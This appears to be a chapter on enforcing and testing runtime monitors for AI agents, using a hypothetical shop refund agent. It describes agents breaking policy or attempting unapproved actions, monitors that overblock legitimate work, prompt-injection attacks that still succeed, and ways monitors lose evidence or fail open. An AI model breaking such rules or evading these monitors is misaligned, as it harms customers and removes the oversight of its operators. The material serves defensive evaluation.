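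A correct program can still fail to enforce a policy if it is configured wrongly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a misconfiguration had left machines in a cybersecurity test connected to the internet. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes its statement that neither the company nor its testing partner knew until additional monitoring detected the problem. Testers should therefore check the settings on the machine where the agent runs, by attempting a harmless connection that the policy forbids. The tools behind the monitor can also have faults. Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The largest empirical study of the protocol's security covered in the *Balkanization* review examined 1,899 open-source servers that offer tools this way and found conventional security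 vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them.

Finally, a monitor may allow everything when it breaks down. Khan tested his wrapper without starting the gate and after killing the gate during a session, and in both cases the wrapper refused to act. He also sent the gate 180,000 malformed requests, and none produced a release.

Some breakdowns are harder to notice because every program keeps running. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) examines framework changes that hide evidence from a monitor or lose its alarm before the alarm can stop anything. If an update to the shop's framework moves the refund amount to a new field, the monitor might read the old, now empty field and treat the refund as €0. In another case, the monitor might read €320 and raise an alarm, but the updated framework doesn't respond to it. A tester should check separately whether the monitor received the evidence and whether the action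 stopped, because the two faults need different repairs.

### A test plan for the shop

The shop can run most of these tests against a test account at its payment provider, with the same versions and settings as the live system.

| Promise | Observable sign of failure | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above €200 goes out before a decision | The provider accepts the refund before the approval service records a decision | 300 runs with varied claims |
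| A rejected refund never goes out | The provider's records contain it, at any time | 300 runs that end in rejection |
| Each refund goes out at most once | The provider's records show two payments for one claim | 300 restarts at random moments |
| No refund goes out after a stop | The provider accepts a refund after the agent software confirms the stop | 300 stops at random moments |
| An approval lapses when the order changes | A refund goes out on the old approval | 300 pairs, one relevant and one irrelevant change in each |
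| Rules and totals survive a restart | A limit is missing or the day's total is wrong | the same 300 restarts |
| The live settings are the intended ones | A harmless forbidden call succeeds | one for each rule, daily and after every change |
| Nothing goes out if the monitor fails | A payment takes place while the monitor is down or after an unreadable request | each kind of breakdown, and 3,000 malformed requests |

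Each set of trials should include ordinary refunds that must go through, because a monitor that blocks everything would otherwise pass every row. The tester also needs a reliable order of events. If the provider's clock is two seconds ahead of the shop's, a refund issued despite the pause can appear to have come after the approval.

Suppose all 300 runs in the first row pass. If each run has the same chance *p* of failing and the runs are independent, the chance of no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 0.05. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), which equals 0.05 when *np* is about 3, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

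With 300 clean runs, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If it handles 40 large refunds a day, that bound still allows a failure every two or three days. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean runs. In Khan's benchmark test, the gate refused none of the 20 legitimate writes, but by the same rule the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as about 14%.

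The bound holds only if the trials are independent. Running the same fully predictable probe 300 times gives the same answer every time and counts as roughly one trial, so the claims, the timing and the machines have to vary. The trials should also resemble real use, since 300 trials of simple refunds provide little evidence about refunds that involve two orders. Once the monitor or the framework changes version, the old trials no longer count towards *n*.

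The bound applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests, but an attacker looks for a case that fails and reuses it. Khan's 12 million matching operations give a bound of about one disagreement in four million for the random sequences he generated. If one rare sequence made the program release a rejected refund, an attacker who knew that sequence would succeed on every attempt. A proof or a check of every possible case is stronger evidence that a control will withstand an attacker, within the limits of what it covers. If the shop hires people to attack the monitor and they fail, it should report who they were, what access they had and how long they tried, and it should not convert their failed attempts into a percentage.

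## Measuring the harm that permitted actions can still do

A monitor that passes every test in the shop's plan will still let the agent pay the wrong M. Lind. That payment isn't counted as a violation, so the shop needs other figures to measure the harm its agent does.

### Harm without a violation

The M. Lind payment was a wrong choice among permitted actions. Actions that are harmless one at a time can also do harm in combination. The agent is allowed to refund €150 for a coat. It is also allowed to tell a customer in writing that they can keep an unwanted item, which makes sense when the postage would cost more than the item. If it does both for the same coat, the shop has given the coat away.

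Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, found a real case of this kind in NVIDIA's published skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. One workflow set no limit on retries, so an agent whose job had failed kept resubmitting it to a cluster of expensive processors. The workflow permitted each submission, but repeating them ran up the cost. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

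Finally, the policy itself may be wrong, incomplete or out of date. R3 allows messages to any address on file. If a customer gave up an email account and somebody else now uses it, the agent can send that person the customer's details without breaking R3.

### What the daily cap is worth

Suppose the agent pays 80 refunds a day, averaging €50, and 5% of them go to people who are owed nothing. The shop then loses €200 a day on those four refunds, even though R1, R2 and R3 all hold.

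R2 limits how much worse this can get. If an attacker finds a wording that makes the agent accept every claim, the monitor still stops paying at €5,000. That is the worst compliant loss for one day, and it assumes that every refund is wrong. If nobody notices for three days, the loss can reach €15,000. In general:

worst loss = daily cap × days until somebody notices × number of times a day the total starts from zero

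The last factor should be 1. If a fault resets the counter once during the day, the factor becomes 2 and the bound doubles to €10,000 a day, or €30,000 over three days. The monitor would still compare every refund correctly with its stored total, but that total would be wrong.

A guarantee that the agent pays only what the shop owes would eliminate all these losses. The enforced rule only limits them, and that limit holds only if the counter is accurate.

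The bound also gives little information about ordinary errors. At €200 a day, they cost €73,000 a year, and after 75 days they have cost as much as the three-day disaster. Lowering the cap would hardly help, because a normal day's refunds come to €4,000. A cap of €4,100 would reduce the worst day's loss by only 18% and would block honest refunds on busy days. Noticing a disaster after one day instead of three would reduce the worst loss by two thirds without blocking any refunds.

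### What experiments mean by "secure"

Experiments on agents usually report how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted. An agent that resists an attack may still get the user's task wrong, so judging it requires both measures. Researchers have tested CaMeL, FIDES, FORGE and VIGIL on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 70 tools (*AgentDojo*, 2024).

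CaMeL uses two models, one that turns the user's request into a program and another that reads untrusted data but has no tools. Before each tool call, an interpreter checks where the values came from and whether the policy allows them to go to that tool. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss in completed tasks as comparatively modest. Both descriptions are closer to the small drop that Tallam cites than to the large one in *Kairos*.

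"Secure" here means that text in an email could not determine which tools were used or cause data to be sent where the policy forbids it. The model that reads the email can still extract the wrong customer number, and the program will then refund that customer if the policy allows it.

**FIDES**, from Microsoft, attaches labels to data. Its main rule forbids consequential tool calls once the agent's model has read untrusted data, and a second rule keeps confidential data from people not cleared for it. FIDES stores untrusted data in variables that the model can pass to tools unread, so the agent can handle an untrusted email and still make consequential tool calls. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. In their test, 152 attacks succeeded against a plain agent without the rules, but none succeeded when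 the rules were enforced, even against that agent.

The variables mainly affect how many tasks the agent completes. Averaged over AgentDojo's four environments, the plain agent completed 84% of its tasks without the rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. On travel tasks, FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger model that reasons at length before it answers.

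The figure of zero attacks depends on what counts as an attack. Three attacks against FIDES still succeeded under AgentDojo's own scoring with the rules in force. Costa and colleagues inspected the successes in all configurations by hand. They removed some because the monitor had blocked the call, and others because the policy permitted what the attacker wanted, such as sending a Slack message without a web link. This is consistent if "secure" means that the rules held, but a person who receives a message written by an attacker may still consider it an attack.

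The agent also obeyed FIDES's rules in a case where it judged badly. Its task was to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were stored in variables, so the model had only details such as dates and amounts. It decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without inspecting the description. AgentDojo counted the task as completed.

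**FORGE** records which messages and tool results may have influenced each proposed action, and applies if-then rules to that record. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare two policies on AgentDojo. One is FIDES's policy, applied to an ordinary agent without the variables. The paper's own policy lets an agent act after reading untrusted data if the user asked for that kind of action and the action's target comes from the user or a trusted record. The agent again used GPT-4o, and the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which by itself prevents some attacks.

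| Policy in force | Attacks that took effect | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.9 s |
| FIDES's policy | 0.3% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.2 s |
| FORGE's policy | 0.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.7 s |

The column for tasks under attack probably understates what the agents could do. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite information that the task needs. In one, the attacker's text replaces the bill that the user asked the agent to pay, so no agent could complete the task.

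The attacks that still succeeded made the agent recommend the attacker's hotel in its final answer. This required no tool call, so the monitor had nothing to check. The agent followed the policy in these runs, but the user got bad advice.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on a group of agents that search US drug labels to judge whether a class of drugs has a certain effect. The agents needed approval before each search session. In 15 trials without enforcement, 40 unapproved requests went through. In 15 trials with FORGE, the agents again attempted 40, but the monitor blocked them all. The agents then obtained approval and tried again. The answer was correct in all 30 trials, so enforcement made no difference to the outcome. It raised the mean time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

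Enforcement did improve outcomes on τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark that Khan used. The share of completed tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. The mean time per trial rose by 5% for the airline and stayed about the same for the shop. The rules in this test define which cancellations are valid and which card should receive a refund, so they cover much of what makes an outcome correct. When the monitor blocks an invalid cancellation, it returns an explanation and the agent can try something else. The monitor blocked at least one call in 68 of the 600 airline trials, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those 68.

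An agent can break a rule and still get a good outcome. In 17 of the 1,368 shop trials without enforcement, the agent looked up products before it had identified the customer, which the shop's written policy forbids. The benchmark gave 13 of those trials full marks because it mainly checks the final state of the database. A report of "no violations" covers only the rules given to the monitor. Both written policies require the agent to make one tool call at a time, but the researchers did not include this in the enforced rules. With FORGE, the airline agents broke this requirement in 34.0% of the turns in which they used tools, compared with 34.5% without FORGE.

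VIGIL takes its rules from the written instructions of the skills an agent uses. A language model translates each instruction into a formal rule about the trace, for example that the agent must validate a file before using it, and a solver checks the trace against the rule. Li and colleagues' main test used 152 recorded runs that people had labelled as violating or harmless. VIGIL caught 69 of the 72 violating runs and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 harmless ones. A language model acting as judge caught 48 and wrongly flagged 5. VIGIL took 4.4 seconds per run, about 4.1 for the translation and 0.3 for the check.

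Because these runs were recordings, the test measures how well VIGIL detects broken rules. It doesn't show whether the agents would have finished their work after a block, or whether the harmless runs produced correct results.

### The cost of blocking legitimate work

In AgentDojo runs without an attack, most refusals interfere with work the user wanted. Under FIDES's policy, FORGE refused at least one action in 287 of 485 such runs, and the agent completed its task in only 10 of those 287. Under its own policy, FORGE refused an action in 151 runs, and the agent completed its task in 36 of those. Costa and colleagues found that most of FIDES's failures were intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rule is meant to prevent.

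False alarms are a bigger burden in ordinary use than in a balanced test. Nearly half of the runs in VIGIL's main test contained a violation, so about nine in ten alarms were justified. If only 1% of runs contained a violation and VIGIL's error rates stayed the same, 10 of every 1,000 runs would violate a rule, and VIGIL would catch nearly all of them. It would also flag about 99 of the 990 harmless runs, so roughly ten out of eleven alarms would be false.

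The shop can work out whether a strict rule is worth its cost. Suppose it adopts the substitute for R5 that allows refunds only against a scanned return, and this sends 20 of the 80 daily refunds to staff, including three of the four wrong ones. If staff recognise all three, the rule saves €150 a day. At six minutes per review and €25 an hour, the reviews cost €50. If the rule sent 60 refunds to staff, the reviews would cost €150, cancelling the saving.

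The manager will probably come under pressure to loosen the rule even while it saves money. Every day 17 customers with honest claims wait for a person to review them, and some will complain, but no one will write in about the wrong payments the rule prevents. Long queues also make the reviews worse. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests cause fatigue, and a supervisor who sees 57 honest refund requests for every three wrong ones may stop reading them.

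Loosening a rule can let some of the harm back in. FORGE's policy is looser than FIDES's, and it nearly doubled the number of completed tasks. But in tests without the repeated user request, it allowed three hotel bookings that an attacker had asked for, out of 4,745 attacked runs. The attacker wanted the most expensive hotel in Paris, and the user had asked for a hotel on the same dates. The hotel was in a trusted catalogue, and the policy did not check the user's price limit. FIDES's policy allowed no such bookings. Many operators would accept so few harmful bookings in exchange for so much more completed work, but they should know that they are taking this risk.

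Costa and colleagues suggest an exception to their own strict rule, under which an agent that learns from an email whether somebody wants a meeting could not then add it to the calendar. They would allow this if a separate model had reduced the email to "yes" or "no", because a single word is unlikely to carry an attacker's instructions. That is reasonable for a calendar, but at the shop the question would be whether the customer has a valid claim, and the customer who wrote the email would largely control the answer.

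Giving the monitor better information is a safer way to reduce blocking. In an example from Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents*, an agent may send a colleague a summary of an email without asking anybody if the colleague was copied on the original. The rule stays as strict as before, and the monitor uses the email's label to decide. It could use the shop's cancellation log in the same way for refunds on cancelled orders, if somebody keeps the log accurate.

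### How accurately can a written policy become a rule?

An enforced rule is usually translated from something a person wrote in ordinary language. If the translation is wrong, even a monitor that works perfectly will enforce the wrong rule.

Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the airline's written policy five times. They enforced each translation on three tasks that had not been used in the translation, with five trials per task. Two of the five translations passed all 15 trials, as did the rules the researchers had written by hand. The other three passed 14, 13 and 10. Five translations from an earlier version of the method did slightly worse on average.

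Seven of the eight failures had a similar cause. Some translations of the airline's policy blocked legitimate cancellations because they required an accepted reason, or a confirmation in the customer's latest message, for every cancellation. Under the policy, the customer's reason matters only if the right to cancel depends on travel insurance.

Every translation of the written policy into rules had passed a check before the test. The researchers recorded what agents did without enforcement, asked a language model which of those actions the policy allowed, and revised the rules until they matched its answers. But the recordings contained only three attempts to cancel, all of them violations, so a rule that blocked every cancellation would also have passed. The same model both translated the policy and judged the actions, so if it misread a sentence the same way twice, the check would not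 reveal the error.

One of VIGIL's false alarms came from a similar mistake. A skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment. Overly broad translations also caused nearly all of ActPlane's wrongful interventions. These cases don't establish that models err on the safe side, because missing rules are harder to notice than overly broad ones, which show up as soon as they block ordinary work. To discover a missing rule, someone has to recognise that an agent has done what the rule should have forbidden.

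There is less evidence about how often people make errors when translating policies into rules. The handwritten airline rules passed their small test, but the same researchers' AgentDojo policy missed the price limit on hotels. The written policies people start from can also contain errors. Li and colleagues examined 216 runs of published skills and confirmed violations in 34. Some occurred because agents ignored a clear instruction, but others came from the instructions themselves. In a skill from the internet company Cloudflare, an example broke the skill's rule about handling secrets. Neither team gave the same policy to several people and measured how often their translations were wrong, so a comparison with language models is not yet possible.

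The shop can run a small version of that experiment by having two people translate the written policy separately, applying both versions to the same past cases, and examining every disagreement. For each rule, the cases should include some that must pass and some that must fail, unlike the airline recordings, which contained no cancellation that should have passed.

### A report with four figures

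A shop can report four figures each period to track how well its control layer is working. The entries below are for an imaginary month with 2,400 refunds under R1, R2 and R3.

| Figure | How the shop obtains it | Entry for the month |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Compare the payment provider's statement and the mail server's log with each enforced rule | None |
| Wrong but permitted actions | Staff check a random sample of paid refunds against order and warehouse records | 10 of 200 wrong, or about €200 a day |
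| Wrongly blocked actions | Staff review every blocked call | 60 of 90 legitimate, with a typical delay of three hours |
| Bounded worst loss | Daily cap × days until somebody notices × number of times a day the total starts from zero | €15,000 in refunds, no bound for messages |

The entry for violations should name the rules it covers, since agents can break a rule that nobody enforces without changing this figure.

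To count the wrong actions that the monitor permitted, somebody has to find out what the shop really owed, because the log shows only that the monitor allowed them. With 10 errors in a sample of 200, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 9%, or between €100 and €360 a day. A larger sample would narrow the range. The shop should draw it from all paid refunds, because a sample of complaints would miss customers who accepted money they were not owed without complaining.

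For wrongly blocked actions, it helps to record whether the monitor misapplied the rule, the translation was too broad or the written rule was too strict. An engineer can fix the first two, but only the manager can decide to change the written rule.

The worst loss depends on how long a problem would go unnoticed, which the shop may only be guessing. If staff check the sample once a week and nobody looks at refunds in between, the right figure is seven days, and the bound is €35,000.

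When the shop changes a rule, it should compare all four figures from before and after the change. If it exempts refunds under €30 from a stricter rule, for example, the number of wrongly blocked refunds will fall at once. The number of wrong refunds may not rise until customers discover the exemption, so the shop should repeat the comparison some months later.

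## Guaranteeing correct behaviour before deployment

The shop's four figures count wrong refunds after the shop has paid them. The manager would prefer a guarantee, before the agent goes live, that it will never issue a wrong refund. This is hard to guarantee, partly because predicting everything a program might do is harder than judging one action it proposes.

### Checking an action and certifying a tool

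David and colleagues prove that a monitor can always decide whether a single event is admissible under their contract, provided that an algorithm can evaluate each part of the contract and the list of resources is finite. If the monitor keeps running totals, each check takes one comparison per resource and one per declared data flow, regardless of the trace's length, plus the time to extract the event and look up addresses.

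Now suppose the agent finds a new tool on the internet, and the shop wants to know in advance whether that tool would ever attempt a forbidden action, on any input. No algorithm can answer this for every tool. The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program *M* and input *x*, whether *M* eventually stops on *x*. Given any *M* and *x*, David and colleagues construct a tool *T* that works like this:

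1. Ignore whatever input the agent supplies.
2. Simulate *M* on *x*, which involves only computation.
3. If the simulation stops, attempt a forbidden action, such as a refund of €1 million without approval.

It follows that

*T* attempts a forbidden action ⟺ *M* halts on *x*.

Anyone with a perfect certifier could now solve the halting problem by building *T* and submitting it. If the certifier approved *T*, *M* would run forever, and if it rejected *T*, *M* would stop. Since nobody can solve the halting problem for all programs, no perfect certifier exists. (The Lean files take this construction as a premise and check only that the conclusion follows from it.)

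As with the script that might delete the order archive, a monitor avoids the problem because it only has to refuse the €1 million when *T* requests it.

The theorem rules out only a certifier that gives the right answer for every tool. A conservative certifier, which may reject some harmless tools, can still be sound. For example, it could reject every script that contains a call to the payment system. No approved script could then pay anybody, but the certifier would also reject scripts that make the call only under a condition that is never true.

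Restricting the language also avoids the problem, because the construction needs a language that can simulate any program and express a forbidden action. If the shop limits the number of steps and the size of the inputs, a certifier could in principle try every case. Linux similarly refuses to load an eBPF program unless its own analysis shows that the program will end. The shop can also run new tools in a sandbox whose only command for contacting the payment system goes through the monitor. David and colleagues recommend a sandbox for tools that an agent acquires while it runs.

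The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. The seL4 team proved the correctness of a kernel it had designed to be verifiable, which is a different task from verifying arbitrary programs.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a guarantee of this kind for AI systems in general. It uses "safety" to mean the most important requirements of correct behaviour, a broader meaning than in the "safety property" that a monitor enforces. The guarantee has three parts.

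The **world model** is a mathematical description of what the system's outputs would cause. It has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it can't predict exactly, it should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few. A model for R5 would include orders, parcels, banks and customers. It can list everything customers might do, such as returning the coat, keeping it or claiming twice, without predicting which they will choose. The proof must then cover each case.

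The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable, using the terms of the world model. For the shop, it could be "every refund goes to a customer whom the shop owes at least that amount at that moment".

The **verifier** produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate can be a proof or a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but checking one is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of a checker at a few hundred lines of code. An untrusted AI system can therefore do the search.

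"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the options for each part, including the world model and the verifier, on a scale, which helps in judging a claim. For example, a vendor might have a flawless proof (near the top of the verifier scale) about a trained simulator that nobody can interpret (level 1 of 5 for world models). The proof would guarantee good behaviour only in the simulator.

Errors in the world model also weaken the guarantee over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a system proved to comply in the model complies in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. Suppose the shop's model is wrong about one refund in a thousand. Over a month of 2,400 refunds, the guaranteed probability of full compliance is 0.999²⁴⁰⁰, or about 9%. The true figure may be much higher, because not every error in the model leads to a wrong payment. A 99%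 guarantee for the month would require a model that is wrong about at most one refund in roughly 240,000.

### Objections and replies

Nobody has an adequate formal definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the word has disputed edge cases, and that whether a piece of advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world. A measurable substitute may work until a system optimises for it. If the shop measured correct refunds by how few complaints it received, an agent could score well by overpaying everyone. Learning the specification from human choices doesn't solve the problem either, because several sets of preferences usually fit the same data, however much there is.

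They reply partly that other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. That seems true, but it only shows that others share the difficulty. Their better reply is that many useful specifications avoid the general concept of harm. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that cannot produce listed pathogens. A specification for a whole system can also be easier to write than one for its parts. For example, "the car hits nothing" is easier to formalise than "the camera software recognises every pedestrian".

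The world model attracts the sharpest criticism. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one group of proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Even with complete laws of nature, predictions would still require accurate data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that physics alone is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans. One of their examples, an agent that diagnoses diseases, has "a model of the human body" as its world model, but they do not supply such a model.

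Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous plan needs a model that is accurate along one path, while a guarantee needs one that covers every path on which something could go wrong. The people who have to approve the AI's model might also be unable to read it, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability where the model describes human behaviour.

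Scale is another problem, because proofs about ordinary software already take a great deal of specialist labour and large neural networks are much harder to verify. The defenders expect AI to do most of this labour. In *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, Max Tegmark describes an automated method that extracted the algorithm from a network trained to add numbers and rewrote it as Python code. His group then proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the code adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Tegmark calls it a toy example. Addition also has an exact specification, so the result is little evidence that the method would work on tasks without one. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to build verified software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for working on the safety of AI itself, and thinks that building only verified tools would be uncompetitive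 with generally capable AI.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has put £59 million into a programme with similar aims, described on its *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple led it at first. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through verified "gatekeepers".

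The plan has changed a good deal. Nora Ammann, the new director, writes in her updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that AI progressed faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building open-source tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple said in an interview (ARIA, 2025) that he would probably have selected no team for the machine-learning phase, because he expected general models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA also cancelled a second call for applications in physical systems, though existing projects in that area continue to their scheduled end. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure.

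The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann still lists energy grids and medical devices among later targets. But the near-term work has shifted from guaranteeing what an AI system does in the physical world to proving things about software, where the specification and the world model are easier to write. This doesn't refute the original idea, but it means that a buyer in 2026 cannot cite the programme as evidence that somebody can guarantee the behaviour of a general-purpose agent.

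### What researchers can prove about neural networks

Most proofs about neural networks concern much narrower properties. The standard one is local robustness. Take a network that gives an image *x* a score *f*ₖ(*x*) for each class *k*, and an image *x*₀ that it puts in class *c*. The network is locally robust at *x*₀ with radius *ε* if, for every image *x* in which no pixel value differs from *x*₀ by more than *ε*,

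*f*_c(*x*) > *f*ₖ(*x*) for every class *k* ≠ *c*.

The property requires that no sufficiently small change to the image changes the answer. Testing cannot establish this because there are too many variants to check. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each may stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² variants.

Verification tools work with ranges instead. Suppose a tiny network has one input *x* between 0.4 and 0.6, and the correct class leads the runner-up by

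*m* = 0.15 − max(0, *x* − 0.5) − max(0, 0.5 − *x*).

Each max term lies between 0 and 0.1. If both could be 0.1 at once, *m* would be −0.05, so this first estimate doesn't prove the property. The tool then splits the range at 0.5. In each half, one of the terms is always 0, so *m* is at least 0.05 and the property holds. Large networks need a huge number of such splits, which take most of the effort.

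The latest published results come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. (VNN-COMP scheduled the next round for July 2026.) Seven tools completed the evaluation. These are some of the tasks they faced:

| Task | Parameters in the network | Inputs that vary | What the tool had to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The certificate holds in every state within set bounds |
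| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | Reworded sentences stay in the same class |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Local robustness |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Among other things, predictions stay in an expected range |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | up to about 150,000 | Changes to one, several or all pixels don't change the class |

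The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 instances in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. The largest network, VGGNet-16, was in a separate part. Its size is a poor guide to how hard the proof is, because in some of its instances only a single pixel can change.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The transformer task uses models with only two or three layers to keep the proofs feasible, and these models classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The models that run agents have many billions of parameters. The sentence task does use language models to reword sentences and turn them into numbers, but the proof covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. If a customer's rewording produces numbers outside the range that the tool examined, the proof does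 not apply.

Verification tools also give wrong results. Kaulen and colleagues counted 62 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. When they accepted counterexamples that missed by no more than a millionth, the count rose to 495. Most of these came from one tool whose developer describes its "no violation" answers as unsound. α,β-CROWN had none on either count. The organisers introduced the tolerance because rounding could make the same input violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another.

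Local robustness is also much weaker than correctness. If the shop's network classifies a photograph of an intact lamp as showing a broken one, a proof of robustness shows that it will make the same mistake on every similar photograph. And a network is usually only one part of a system. In their report on a 2026 competition for controllers, Sasaki and colleagues point out that VNN-COMP covers networks by themselves, while their competition covers the behaviour of a physical system controlled by a network.

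### Proving what the model produced

Developers can often verify an AI system's output without proving anything about the model. If the system writes a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, Lean can check the proof and will reject it if it has a gap, even if the model guessed, copied or tried to cheat. Lean can check mathematical proofs in the same way. As Ammann observes, trust then depends mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to read carefully.

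Suppose the shop asks an AI system for a function that calculates refunds, and specifies that a refund is never more than the price paid. A function that always returns €0 meets this specification, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. To rule this function out, the shop has to add that if the warehouse has scanned the return, the refund equals the price minus any earlier refunds. Somebody still has to notice that the specification omits delivery charges.

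Formal mathematics has the same weakness. A theorem about "every whole number that is both even and odd" is true whatever it claims, because there are no such numbers. A reader who sees only that Lean accepted the proof could mistake the theorem for a discovery. Reviewers should also list the axioms a proof uses, since a proof can assume the hard part as an axiom.

Writing the specification is easiest where one already exists. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C into Rust. The specification is that both programs behave alike, so the C program already defines most of the required behaviour. Copying that behaviour would also copy its faults, so they also require the new program to be free of specified types of security vulnerability.

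This approach suits things that somebody can examine before using them, such as a refund calculator. The decision about which M. Lind to pay cannot be examined in advance unless the shop has a record of debts, which would make R5 enforceable anyway.

### An unverified controller with a verified fallback

Aviation and control engineers have long had to use components that they cannot prove correct. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified fallback and a switch that selects which one is in control. The standards organisation ASTM International describes this kind of arrangement for aircraft as run-time assurance in its standard practice F3269.

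For example, an AI system might drive an automated cart towards a wall in a shop's warehouse. The fallback is the brake, which slows the cart by at least 2 m/s², so at speed *v* the cart needs at most *v*²/4 metres to stop. The switch between the AI and the brake runs every 0.1 seconds and has to allow for the worst the AI could do before the next check. If the motor can add at most 1 m/s², a cart at 4 m/s could travel 0.405 metres in that time and reach 4.1 m/s, from which it needs up to another 4.2025 metres to stop. The switch therefore applies the brake if the wall is less than about 4.61 metres away.

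The proof is by induction, like the one for the contract monitor. The cart starts with room to stop. Whenever the switch leaves the AI in charge, the cart will still have room to stop at the next check. Otherwise, the brake takes over and stops the cart in time. So the cart never hits the wall, whatever the AI does.

Before deployment, the engineers prove that the brake stops the cart from any state they consider recoverable and that the switching condition leaves enough room to stop. At run time, the system checks the condition every tenth of a second and switches to the brake if the condition no longer holds. The engineers prove nothing about the AI, which may still drive to the wrong shelf. The proof also depends on a small model of the world. If the floor is wet and the brake slows the cart at only 1 m/s², the cart needs 8 metres to stop from 4 m/s and will hit the wall.

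Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar design in their example of a self-driving car. Monitors check whether the assumptions about road and weather still hold. If they don't, a backup system with a smaller specification and weaker assumptions takes over.

The arrangement works only if engineers know a safe state and a reliable way to reach it. A cart can reach one by stopping, but an aircraft in flight needs a fallback with a route to a landing, and the switch has to act while that route is still open. For the shop's payments, refusing a refund is safe because the money stays where it is. But if the agent is moving customer records to a new database, stopping halfway may leave both databases unusable, so the fallback has to restore the old one, and somebody has to verify that it can.

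A fallback that can act could even make R4 enforceable. If a verified program could pay valid claims, the switch could send it every claim still open after 48 hours. The shop has no such program because it can't verify which claims are valid. Its staff are a sensible fallback, but not a verified one.

### Choosing between a proof, a bound and no deployment

A guarantee of correctness makes sense if somebody can define "correct" in terms the system can look up, and if the model of the surroundings is small enough for people to check. It should also be worth the effort. The shop's wrong refunds cost about €73,000 a year. If calculation errors caused a tenth of that, proving the refund calculator correct would save at most €7,300 a year, and it would not stop the agent from confusing customers who share a name.

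| Choice | When it fits | Example at the shop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the component | It is small, changes rarely and has an exact specification | The monitor's rule for R2 | Wrong specification, wrong data or a fault in the surrounding software |
| Prove the output | The AI produces something that a checker can examine before use | An AI-written refund calculator | The specification leaves out something the shop wanted |
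| Enforce a bound | Nobody can fully specify correct behaviour, but the worst permitted loss is tolerable and there is a safe fallback | The agent's refunds under R1, R2 and R3 | Permitted errors, up to €15,000 if a disaster goes unnoticed for three days |
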